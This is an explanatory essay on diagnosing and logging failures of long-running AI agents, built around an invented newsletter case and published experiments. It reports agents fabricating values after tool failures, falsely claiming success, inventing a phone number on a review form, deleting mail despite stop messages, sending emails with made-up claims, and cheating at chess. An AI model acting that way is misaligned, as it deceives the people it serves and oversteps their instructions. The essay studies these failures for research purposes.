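# What a low-budget AI agent's failures reveal: recording and classifying unexpected behaviour in open-ended experiments

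## What a low-budget agent experiment is and what its failures could mean

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses software tools and chooses its next steps toward a goal. In recent years researchers, companies and hobbyists have given agents broad assignments, such as running a small shop or getting a phone app into Apple's store, and watched what happened over hours or weeks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such experiments and found reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship between cost and task difficulty.

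Almost anyone with an account at a model provider can run an experiment at the cheap end of that range, but the results are hard to interpret. When an agent does something odd, the cause might be the model, the software around it, the wording of the goal, or the budget running out.

### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and puts out text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that, on its own, the model has no memory between calls and stops after one answer. It cannot open a web page or send an email, only write a request to do so in an agreed format. The scaffold, ordinary software around the model, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" only for the prompts and tool descriptions and calls the program that runs this loop a "harness",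 while *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The wider sense, which covers both, is more convenient for tracing failures.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's loop. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the history so far. The model, often after some reasoning, writes a reply that usually contains a tool call. The scaffold adds the result of the call, or an error message, to the history, and the next step begins. The loop runs for anywhere from a few steps to thousands, until a reply marks the task as finished or the run hits a limit on steps, time or cost.

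The model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, also limits long runs. A run of several days outgrows this window, so many scaffolds replace older history with a summary, a step called compaction. Some also provide a long-term memory, often just a file that the model can write to and read later. The model has no other record of what happened a week earlier.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had tools to read, write and list files and set its own tasks over repeated runs. It often set itself the same task again. In some cases it had stored nothing about the earlier task, and in others it had stored the result without the task. Someone who saw only the list of tasks could easily have mistaken the repetition for a preference. Anthropic's guide notes that a test of an agent tests the scaffold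 and model together, so saying that the agent failed does not yet attribute the failure to the model.

### Open-ended runs and what counts as failure

A benchmark task has a defined input and a defined criterion of success, and a program usually grades the result. An open-ended setting, as Nachkov and colleagues use the term, has no fixed end state, time horizon or final objective. In practice the boundary between the two is blurry. Kapoor and colleagues sort evaluations by five features, none of which they treat as decisive on its own: whether the agent works among live users and services, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether people may step in to help, and whether the researchers mainly read logs or mainly compute a score.

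Their own experiment shows why a pass-or-fail result is not enough. They gave an agent a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and told it to develop and publish a simple iPhone app. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later, so the run met its goal, but the agent had invented a phone number to fill in Apple's review form.

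Failure therefore has to be judged against a standard, and there are at least four. An agent can miss its goal, as when the app never ships or nobody downloads it. It can break an instruction while pursuing the goal. It can report something untrue, which seems to be common. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies, found that agents frequently reported accomplishing goals they had not achieved. Catching false reports requires checking outside the conversation. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Finally, an agent can harm people who never agreed to take part. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents in the AI Village project that attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

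An agent can meet either standard and fail the other. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails because it deletes a whole branch of the code. Both get the same score if the test is pass/fail.

### Four ways to be short of money

"Low-budget" can mean a cheap model, few tokens, few runs or few people to read the logs. Each limit distorts the evidence differently, and an experiment can have some of these limits without the others.

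A cheap model fails more often, but the choice of model also changes the mix of failures. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke a tool in 2,100 runs spread over four models. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, reached the right answer in 18.9% of runs and asserted a false one in 25.9%, compared with 67.6% and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9%) but asserted a false one more than three times as often (19.0%). A finding about one cheap model may therefore not carry over to another.

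Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text. If tokens run short, the experiment stops early and its outcome remains unknown. Kapoor and colleagues spent roughly $1,000, about $975 of it on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The checks initially cost $35 an hour, a rate at which $20 lasts 34 minutes.

When an experiment has few runs, an observed failure proves that the behaviour can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. A thousand runs of a weak model can give a reliable failure rate for that model.

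The shortage of people to read transcripts is probably the easiest to overlook. Kapoor and colleagues report that transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. They checked on their agent daily but found the invented phone number only in a later review. A lone researcher who skims the transcripts will mostly find failures that are obvious or funny.

### An invented example: the newsletter agent

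The following case is invented. A researcher gives an agent $20 of credit a week and tells it to build an audience for a newsletter about city gardening and to report every Friday. The agent runs on a cheap model and has web search, an email tool, a tool that retrieves the number of subscribers from a mailing service, and a file for notes. On the third Friday it reports 140 subscribers, but the mailing service lists nine.

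A failure in a low-budget agent experiment has six possible explanations: a faulty tool, an unclear instruction, a scaffold or memory error, an exhausted budget, the agent's inability to do the task, and the agent's disposition. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) separate causes in the environment, such as missing tools and ambiguous tasks, from causes in the agent. They advise dealing with the environment first because it can confound everything else. That order is sensible for these experiments too.

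The mailing service might return a reply marked "ok" that contains a stale or garbled number. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this case by making Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that never returned a usable value and varying whether the reply carried an error status. With an error status and a typical operator's prompt, the model never misreported. With an "ok" status and the value redacted, 45.3% of its answers were dishonest by the paper's definition, which covers made-up or relayed values and false excuses for giving none. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when the data was truncated but plausible, against 15.3% when the system refused access outright. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up, and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was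 48,750.

An unclear instruction could cause a failure even when every tool works. "Audience" might mean subscribers, website visitors, or the 140 people the agent had emailed. Instructions can also have gaps that nobody noticed. Sethi and colleagues checked nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether the retrieval had worked before answering cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. The tendency to answer dishonestly is still real, but because one sentence nearly removes it, it is a poor basis for claims about how the model behaves in general.

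The scaffold may also be at fault. The agent might have written "target: 140 subscribers" in its notes, and a later summary might have dropped the word "target". Simon Willison, a programmer, reposted a case of this kind from February 2026. Summer Yue had asked an agent running on the OpenClaw scaffold to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for permission before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the instruction was lost in the process. The agent started clearing out old mail and continued through three messages telling it to stop. The lost instruction explains only why it started. It may have continued because the scaffold held the new messages back, or because the model received them and carried on anyway. Telling which happened would require a log of what the model received.

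A scaffold error can also make a model seem unintelligent. When users complained in 2026 that the coding agent Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic found that it had lowered the default effort setting and that a separate caching change had dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation.

The budget might have run out on Thursday, leaving enough credit to write a report but not to check the number. It is uncertain whether this kind of pressure leads agents to fabricate. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that retried three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This goes against an explanation they considered, that agents retry a broken call, run low on steps and then make something up. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the group that retried at most once includes the runs where the tool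 returned plausible bad data and gave the agent no visible reason to retry.

Inability deserves a good deal of weight as an explanation when the model is cheap. The service might have returned a long page of records that the model miscounted. Anthropic's guide advises that when a frontier model scores zero across many attempts, the task is probably broken, but a researcher using a 4-billion-parameter model can't rely on that rule. Inability might also explain why the newsletter has only nine subscribers, though that is a separate failure from the false report and may well have a separate cause.

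The remaining explanation is disposition, since the model had the true figure, could read it, had credit left and a clear instruction, and still reported 140. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. They compare research on AI "scheming" with the 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, where devoted researchers read meaning into selected anecdotes. They warn that perfect behaviour is not a proper null hypothesis, since random variation alone will produce lapses. In discussing a study of models cheating at chess, they accept its finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but object that the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves that might just be bad ones.

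The invented phone number is stronger evidence of a disposition than most anecdotes, because the same agent had asked its operators for help with credentials, so it was clearly able to ask. Even in this case, Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their own instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The same kind of truncated reply led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs overall but 27.2% of DeepSeek's, so the fault and the model both contributed. Kaynar and colleagues calculate that the type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, 1.6 times as much as the choice of model, which explained about 4%. That leaves most of the variation to the particular tasks, combinations of causes, and luck.

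### Chance

Chance can make any of the six explanations apply in one run and not in the next, so it is not counted as a seventh. A model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list, and a different early pick can send the agent to a different web page and change the rest of the run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks and found that repeats of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness of the picks, to zero did not prevent this, because the computing hardware and software also introduce small differences. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

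Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to describe the difference between a steady error and an erratic one. They split a model's error over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. In the paper's experiments, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer models reasoned and acted. This matters for agents that run for weeks, although the experiments used much shorter tasks.

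Separating error into bias and variance requires a correct answer to measure against. The newsletter's correct subscriber count is nine, but a goal like "build an audience" has no correct answer. If ten reruns all reported about 140 subscribers, the error would be mostly bias. If they reported 3, 9, 60 and 400, it would be mostly variance. Bias alone would not establish a disposition in the agent, since a mailing tool that returned 140 every time would produce the same error.

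### Failure, surprise and artefact

A failure is a result that falls short of some standard, while a surprise is one that differs from the expectations the researchers wrote down beforehand. People tend to confuse the two because failures make better stories, but many failures are unsurprising. For example, nine subscribers after three weeks on a cheap model is about what one would predict.

Surprises can also be successes. While waiting for Apple, the agent that Kapoor and colleagues ran began, without prompting, to hand status checks to subagents and keep shorter notes, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, although the solution was better for the customer than the expected one. How much can be concluded from a surprise depends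 partly on the number of runs. Without a written expectation, it is also hard to know afterwards whether anything surprising happened.

An artefact is behaviour caused by the tools, the environment or the instructions rather than by the model's own tendencies. If the mailing service returned a false count of 140 subscribers and the agent copied it into the report, the false count is an artefact. It is still a failure and misleads the newsletter's owner just as much, but the mailing tool is what needs fixing. A researcher who runs the same model with a working tool should not expect the same error.

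## What to record during a long run

To find out whether the newsletter agent copied a false count or invented one, the researcher needs a record of what the mailing service returned on the third Friday and what text then reached the model. The agent's report contains neither. A transcript copied from a chat window is usually not enough, because it tends to omit the scaffold's instructions, the raw tool replies and whatever the scaffold had cut from the history. Rerunning the experiment is a poor substitute for the record, since the next run will probably take a different path.

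A usable log has an entry for every step. This entry, from the same invented example, covers the step just before the agent writes its third report.

```
run / step          newsletter-01 / 412
time                2026-11-20 16:02:11 UTC
model requested     small-model-2026-09
model returned      small-model-2026-09
settings            temperature 1.0; reasoning effort low
scaffold version    commit 4f2a91c, no uncommitted changes
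prompt as sent      prompts/0412.json (history shortened at step 398)
output              "I'll check the count before I write the report."
tool call           get_subscribers(list="city-gardening")
raw tool result     {"status": "ok", "count": 9}
passed to model     unchanged
cost                $0.004 this step; $19.61 of $20.00 this week
memory changes      none
human intervention  none
reason for stopping none, run continues
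```

Suppose the agent reports 140 subscribers at step 413. The mailing tool returned nine and the scaffold passed the reply on unchanged, so the tool is not at fault. An exhausted budget is also unlikely, because the remaining 39 cents would pay for nearly a hundred more steps at the current price. A memory error is still possible, so the researcher should open the saved prompt for step 413 and check whether it contained the nine, the 140 or both.

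### Identifiers, time, versions and settings

Every saved prompt, tool output and copy of a file should carry a run number and a step number. Without these numbers, a researcher can't compare attempts and so can't test whether chance explains a result. If a run crashes and resumes, the second part needs its own identifier and a pointer to the first. Each record should also include the time, so that the researcher can test for a faulty tool by checking the times against a service's outages or the mailing company's own list of sign-ups.

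The model's name needs two fields, one for the model the scaffold requested and one for the model that answered. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for monitoring AI software, has a separate field for each. The two models can differ when an experiment goes through a reseller or when a provider substitutes another model. A sudden drop in quality halfway through a run might then come from a change of model, which matters for judging both inability and disposition. Every entry also needs the model's settings, which can change while the name stays the same, as happened when Claude Code's effort setting was lowered.

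The scaffold changes as well. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) open-source framework for testing AI systems, has fields for installed software versions and for whether the code had unsaved changes. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, it also stores configuration changes made during a run, with the time, the person and any reason given. Without this record, a researcher who raises the token limit on day four and forgets about it may not know why the agent improved on day five.

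Even a careful list of settings can differ from what actually ran. A developer writing for O'Reilly, the technology publisher, left an agent overnight on a rented GPU to improve a program that trains a small model. The agent could edit one file, trained for five minutes per experiment, and kept a change only if it beat the best result so far. It ran 40 experiments, kept nine, and improved the validation loss by 5.9% before progress stopped. The developer then found in the logs that a linter, a program that checks and tidies code, had been changing a learning-rate setting from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file. The agent compared versions of the file in Git but never looked at the file as it stood when training began. It kept proposing ideas and recording plausible results under a setting it had not chosen.

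Someone who read only the agent's proposals might have concluded that the model had run out of ideas, which may be partly true. The developer describes no rerun with the linter switched off, so the linter explains the wrong setting but may not explain the plateau. The developer also estimates that four hours were lost, but 40 five-minute experiments take three hours and twenty minutes. Recording the time of every step would show whether the gaps between experiments were long or the estimate is rough.

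The developer can guard against this by checking the file before every experiment. The scaffold can compute a hash of the file when the agent saves it and again just before the program starts. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change, so if the two differ, something else has edited the file. Having the program print the settings it has loaded also helps.

### The prompt as sent

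The most valuable field, and the one home-made logs most often lack, is probably the full prompt exactly as the model received it after any shortening. Researchers can use it to check for unclear instructions and memory errors. In Summer Yue's inbox case, it would have shown whether compaction removed her instruction.

Reading the prompt can also overturn a finding about an agent's ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a public ranking of AI agents, reports that one agent in the official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, had examples from the test in its prompt. Its successes looked like skill to anyone who saw only its answers.

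An agent's step-by-step messages may not include everything the model saw. NVIDIA, whose Relay software exports agent logs, warns that full requests can also contain history, tool definitions and system instructions. It advises users to keep the full requests if they need to rebuild the model's input.

Storing each message once, and keeping a list of the messages that made up the prompt at each step, preserves every prompt without saving repeated copies. Saving each prompt in full creates many repeats because the scaffold sends the whole history again at each step. If each step adds one message and nothing shortens the history, N steps produce N(N + 1)/2 copies of messages, or 500,500 for a run of 1,000 steps. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that removing such repeats, together with better compression, made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, with larger savings on longer tasks.

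### Output, tool calls and raw results

The output field holds everything the model returned, including the tool call with its exact arguments and, where the provider supplies it, the model's reasoning. A wrong argument suggests that the model could not use the tool or misread the instruction, while a correct call followed by a bad reply suggests a faulty tool.

If the scaffold alters a tool's reply, the log should include both the version the tool returned and the version the model received. Scaffolds often cut long replies, and Kaynar and colleagues found that truncated but plausible data was especially likely to lead to fabrication. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists a field for the size of a tool result before and after such a cut. According to the same reference, Inspect's entries for commands in the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent works, keep only 100 lines of output,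 so long outputs should go into separate files.

Error messages deserve the same care. Dubois and colleagues recount that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. The messages exposed the full path of the evaluation's files, with a folder name such as "/benchmark/". Dubois and colleagues credit Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) with discovering this, only later, in *Introducing Docent*, which presents a system for analysing agent transcripts.

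An agent that refuses a request after reading such a path may object to the request, or it may have recognised a test. The leak does not show that any model changed its behaviour, but every refusal that followed could have either explanation. A log that recorded only "tool error" in place of the message would have hidden the problem. In a small experiment, the researcher can give folders, accounts and email addresses neutral names, and search the saved prompts for words like "test" and "eval" before the real run.

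Each line also needs a label showing whether the model, the scaffold, a tool, the grader or a person produced it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 public records from the airline part of TAU-bench on the same public ranking and found actions by the grading program in 68% of them. To work out the right answer, the grader had replayed the correct actions in the agent's environment, which added them to the agent's list. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the complete correct sequence appeared. Labels would have prevented the grader's actions from being mistaken for the agent's.

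### Cost, memory, people and stopping

The cost field should give the tokens and price of the step, the running total and the limit, so that a researcher can test whether the budget ran out. The total can be wrong, and comparing it with the provider's bill takes only a minute. Liu found that the ranking's software had counted exactly double the true number of tokens in 70 of 134 runs and the correct number in 46. Two nested layers of software had each logged the same call, and the total included both. One run appeared at $149.98 when the true cost was $74.99. A scaffold that enforced a $20 limit with this double counting would stop the agent after $10 of real spending.

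The scaffold should save a copy of each notes file, with the step number, whenever the file changes. If "target: 140 subscribers" became "140 subscribers" at step 398, the copies will show it. A summary that replaces older history also changes the agent's memory, so the scaffold should save that too.

Human interventions include every message, approval, password and correction, as well as actions outside the conversation, such as restarting a server or adding credit. People most easily forget to record the actions outside the conversation. If the record omits these interventions, a reader may credit the agent with a recovery its operator carried out, or blame it for following an instruction someone gave in passing.

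The last field is the reason for stopping. The agent may have declared the task finished, hit a limit, or crashed, or its operator may have switched it off. A run that stopped at a spending limit is censored, meaning its outcome is unknown, but software often records it as a failure. On the airline test, the grader scored an episode only if it ended in a particular way. A general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the grader scored only 51% of its episodes, compared with 98% for an agent built for the test. The software recorded the ungraded episodes as failures. When Liu graded them, the general agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and a 13-point gap between the two agents closed.

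A record of "time limit reached" may need a note on what the run was waiting for. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four tasks in which the software never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so those attempts timed out whatever the agent did.

### Evidence from outside the run

The agent's account of its own work also needs to be checked. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which an agent claims more than it has done, in 1.8% of 4,788 coding sessions from a collection called SWE-chat and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from a second collection. The rates are low and evidently depend on the setting, but an agent that reports every day for a month has many chances to oversell.

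The procedure in that work starts with a list of everything the agent claimed to have done or verified, such as that all tests pass. A researcher can make the same list at the end of a run and look for evidence, obtained independently of the agent, for each claim. For the newsletter, a separate script with its own login could download the subscriber list every night. Nightly checks are better than a single check on Friday because they also show whether the count was ever 140.

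These checks can also be wrong. *How agents fail* describes a small experiment in which all 16 test scenarios passed although the agent had made no tool calls. A mistake in how the sandbox handled file paths had locked the agent out of its files, and doing nothing apparently met the criteria. Before a long run, it helps to try the check on an untouched environment, where it should fail, and on a correct result made by hand, where it should pass.

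The log should be stored where the agent cannot write to it. An agent with command-line access can alter any file its account has permission to alter, and it might damage the log without meaning to hide anything, for example by deleting a large folder to free disk space or overwriting a file that has a convenient name. The scaffold should therefore write the log from outside the sandbox, under a different account, and copy it to another machine at intervals. A changelog for Inspect, an established tool from UK AISI, includes a fix to stop agent commands from bypassing transcript recording, though this is no evidence that an agent ever exploited the gap. If the log contains grading notes or the researcher's expectations, the agent should not be able to read it either.

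### Expectations written down beforehand

Safety work on AutoGPT, one of the first popular agents, provides an early example of writing down expectations before a run. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) audited 1,965 agent outputs and listed the actions they expected and would permit in each of 29 tests. A monitoring program could then stop a run that went beyond those limits, and it ranked suspect behaviour for people to examine. The lists were meant to prevent harm, but a small experiment can use the same kind of list to identify unexpected behaviour.

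One page of predictions is enough. The newsletter's owner might have predicted fewer than 30 subscribers after three weeks, several failed tool calls a week, no email to anyone who has not signed up, and a one in ten chance that any given report contains a wrong count. The false 140 is then less surprising than it seems, because the chance of at least one wrong count in three reports is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, if the errors are independent. An email to strangers would clearly contradict the predictions. Sending the page to a colleague on the first day records its date and removes the temptation to improve it later.

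No list will anticipate everything. *How agents fail* describes a scenario that tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would notice exposed source files. The newer Sonnet 4.6 took an unforeseen route through it, so the scenario instead tested whether the model remembered its original purpose while repairing something else. Such a result is worth keeping, labelled as unpredicted, and it makes a good written expectation for the next run.

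### What recorded reasoning can show

If the model's reasoning before the false report reads "the service returned 9, but the target was 140, so I will report 140", a faulty tool and a miscount are both very unlikely explanations. If it reads "my notes give 140 subscribers", the researcher should check the notes. Reasoning is most useful when it points to something that another field can confirm.

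Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out an important detail. The log should mark the reasoning field as full, summarised or missing. When the provider reports reasoning tokens separately, as OpenTelemetry's list allows, comparing the count with the length of the text gives a rough check. If the log shows 3,000 reasoning tokens but only 80 words of text, most of the reasoning was left out.

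Even an agent's full reasoning may not show what caused its action. Researchers have found that a hint planted in a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The reasoning may also accurately report a false belief, as it would if the overnight agent had attributed its results to a learning rate of 0.5 when the file contained 0.3.

What a model leaves out is even weaker evidence of its reasoning than what it says. In a study of provoked failures on its alignment blog, Anthropic chose its main cases from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being in an evaluation, but cautioned that this was far from sufficient to show that the model didn't suspect one. A model in AgentHarm that read the "/benchmark/" path without remarking on it might still have concluded that it was being tested. A stated reason becomes much more credible if the behaviour changes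 when the researcher removes that reason and restarts from a saved state.

### Choosing a log format

Three existing formats cover most of these fields. The first is the log format of Inspect, a framework for running and grading tests. The second, Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, defines a common file layout for agent histories. Harbor, a library for running agents in sandboxes, can produce these files from Claude Code, Codex and other agents. The third, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, extends a general standard for monitoring running software.

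| | UK AISI's Inspect | Harbor's ATIF | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt as sent | Stored for each model call | Messages by step; the full request only if the exporter adds it | Off by default |
| Tool result | Stored, with cuts marked | Stored with the step | Off by default |
| Human intervention | Separate entries for approvals and typed input | A step with the source "user" | No field of its own |
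| Reason the run stopped | Own field | No field of its own | Only the reason each model call ended |

For a new experiment by one person, Inspect is the safest choice if the agent can run inside it. OpenTelemetry is the most likely to leave a researcher without needed data, because a week of logging with its default settings records token counts and times but no prompts, outputs or tool results. Its GenAI conventions also had no official release as of August 21, 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*), so the log should name the version it follows.

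ATIF suits people who already use an agent that Harbor supports. Its newer field list, which the programming-language project Go (2026) has published as code, includes a reference to the file where a run continues and a flag for steps copied from an earlier history. In a sample file, Go leaves out the costs of the copied steps so that nobody counts them twice. The same file gives "user" as the source of a request to summarise the work so far, although the request appears to come from the scaffold. Human interventions should therefore go into the format's free-form "extra" field, along with the reason for stopping. It is worth keeping both the ATIF file and the agent's native session file because, according to Harbor's *Loading trajectories*, the native file reloads without loss but only in the same agent, whereas ATIF files can move between agents.

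### Short storage, short reading time and personal data

Text takes up little space, so a small experiment can usually keep all of it. Inspect's default file type is about an eighth of the size of plain text files with the same content. If something has to be deleted, images and repeated messages should go before the prompts on either side of each shortening of the history, the raw tool results and the reason for stopping. By default, Inspect keeps the raw traffic with the provider only for the first few calls and for errors. UK AISI documents an option that saves all of it, which is worth the space for a single long run that nobody can repeat.

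Reading time is usually limited. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. They also recommend looking at runs with tool errors, runs that came close to a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Around an interesting moment, they suggest reading about five turns on either side. A reader should also sample a few stretches at random, since someone who looks only at errors will miss a false report that shows no sign of a problem. Programs can search the rest. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before the analysis, which made sense for a test with hundreds of attempts. In an open-ended experiment, incomplete runs may be the ones the budget cut short, so it is better to keep and label them.

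The newsletter agent's log will contain subscribers' addresses and perhaps their private replies. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and outputs are likely to include personal data, and describes a way to store them separately, with their own access controls, and keep only a reference in the main log. A small project can do much the same with two copies. The scaffold strips passwords and access keys before it writes anything. The researcher keeps the original encrypted and sets a date for deleting it, then reads and shares a second copy. In that copy each person has a consistent label, such as "person 17", so a reader can still tell when five emails went to the same stranger.

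Removing the data too early can destroy evidence. If a program had replaced every phone number in the log of the iPhone app experiment with "phone", nobody could have told the agent's invented number from a real one. The second copy should therefore mark whether each detail came from the researcher, a tool or the model.

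## Case reports of single long runs

Many public accounts of long-running agents are case reports, in which a team runs one agent or a handful and describes what happened, with extracts from the log. A case report can trace a failure back through hundreds of steps to where it began, which a table of scores cannot do. But the team chooses which episodes to report after seeing them, and often has only one run to choose from.

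### The AI Village

In the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, agents from competing companies work side by side in public. Between April and December 2025 the project gave 16 goals to 19 models, as Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* Each agent had its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a place in a group chat. The goals were broad (one was to raise money for charity), and each took 20 to 80 hours of running time. The project started with four agents working two hours every weekday and ended the year with 11 agents working four hours a day.

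While human visitors were advising them in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. After the team closed the chat to visitors, the agents sold about $200 of merchandise, and one agent's newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week. They also recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, but it had no control condition.

The best-known failure happened while the agents were organising the event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a non-existent contact list of 93 people, the other agents accepted it, and the group lost more than eight hours. Tekofsky attributes the spread of the error to sycophantic agreement. That may be right, but agents that had no habit of checking a colleague's message would have behaved the same way. The origin of the list is a little clearer. According to Tekofsky, o3 regularly filled gaps with plausible placeholder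 data and later lost track of having made it up. This resembles the error of the newsletter agent whose note lost the word "target".

During the merchandise competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the misses in its memory as system faults, which led it to predict more faults. Eventually it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help", and the team intervened.

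At least three of the six explanations apply here. The misclicks were a matter of ability, since models from early 2025 were poor at using a mouse and screen. Gemini's belief that the system was broken came partly from memory, because each wrong note made the next misreading more likely. That leaves disposition to explain the despairing tone and perhaps the readiness to blame the computer. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same pattern. The Village can't be used to answer this, because it keeps only one persistent instance of each model. Since Gemini reread its old complaints every morning, two weeks of them are much closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

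After several agents made false claims, the team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. That is about one summary in 1,700, which understates how often agents lie when they have occasion to, because most steps probably gave them none. The search also missed falsehoods that came with no stated intention. Claude agents tried to send about 300 outreach emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game. Only a few dozen arrived, because the other addresses did not exist.

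Tekofsky also writes that Claude agents exaggerate their achievements, OpenAI agents abandon their goals for spreadsheets, and Gemini agents assume that things are broken. The claim about spreadsheets has somewhat better support than the other two, since o3 and GPT-5 both worked on spreadsheets for weeks. But all these agents shared a chat and could influence one another. In a video-game competition in the Village, agents copied each other's choice of game. When the team reran the competition without the shared chat, agents stayed with whichever game they opened first.

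The comparison over time has a similar difficulty. By late 2025, GPT-5.2 had not invented any resources, and Gemini 3 Pro had carried on through setbacks without expressing distress. Most of the improvement is probably due to better models, but the team had also changed the agents' instructions after several incidents and retired o3 for derailing the other agents.

The Village continued in 2026 with newer models, and so did the inflated claims. *GPT-5.6 Sol*, AI Digest's profile of one of the agents, describes how Sol began auditing the others. Sol found that 13 of the 38 forecasts Kimi K3 had marked as correct were already true when Kimi made them, and that a figure of 7,599,000 "tips" from Grok was a label, not a count. Sol also lowered its own reported trading profit. It made errors too, and once duplicated a teammate's work after confusing itself with a model called GPT-6 Sol. In 2025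 a false claim had spread through the group unchecked, so an agent that checks claims is a notable change, although this is the history of only one agent.

### Four research projects and an agent that set its own tasks

A case report is more useful when the team repeats the attempt on different problems. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts at the research group Lossfunk to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Six agents running mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and reviews, while Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

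Trehan and Chopra name six recurring failure modes:

- falling back on defaults from the training data, as when the coding agent kept reinstalling an abandoned software library after instructions to use another;
- drifting from the planned method to a simpler one when the work got hard;
- losing track of earlier decisions and settings;
- announcing success when the results had plainly failed;
- knowing too little about the field, for example by testing a hypothesis against a baseline that performed 95% below its published level;
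- designing poor experiments, which the paper calls a lack of scientific taste.

One project combined the last of these with drift. The plan was to train a planner that searches through possible futures in an unpredictable world. The agent's code gave the planner inputs in batches, but the planner could handle only one at a time. After an hour it had completed less than 1% of the training steps, and the cloud service's time limit then ended the job. Claude Code dropped the search and switched to a standard method. The simplified experiment was also uninformative, because the test world was so easy that both the new method and the baseline avoided every catastrophe.

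A programming error and a time limit started this drift. Only the choice to change the method, instead of fixing the error or asking for more time, looks like a tendency of the model. Claude Code didn't hide the change but wrote down the new strategy, and the agent that reviewed the results pointed out that the method's name no longer fitted. The scaffold also partly caused the false announcements of success, because the reviewing agents had relied on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs.

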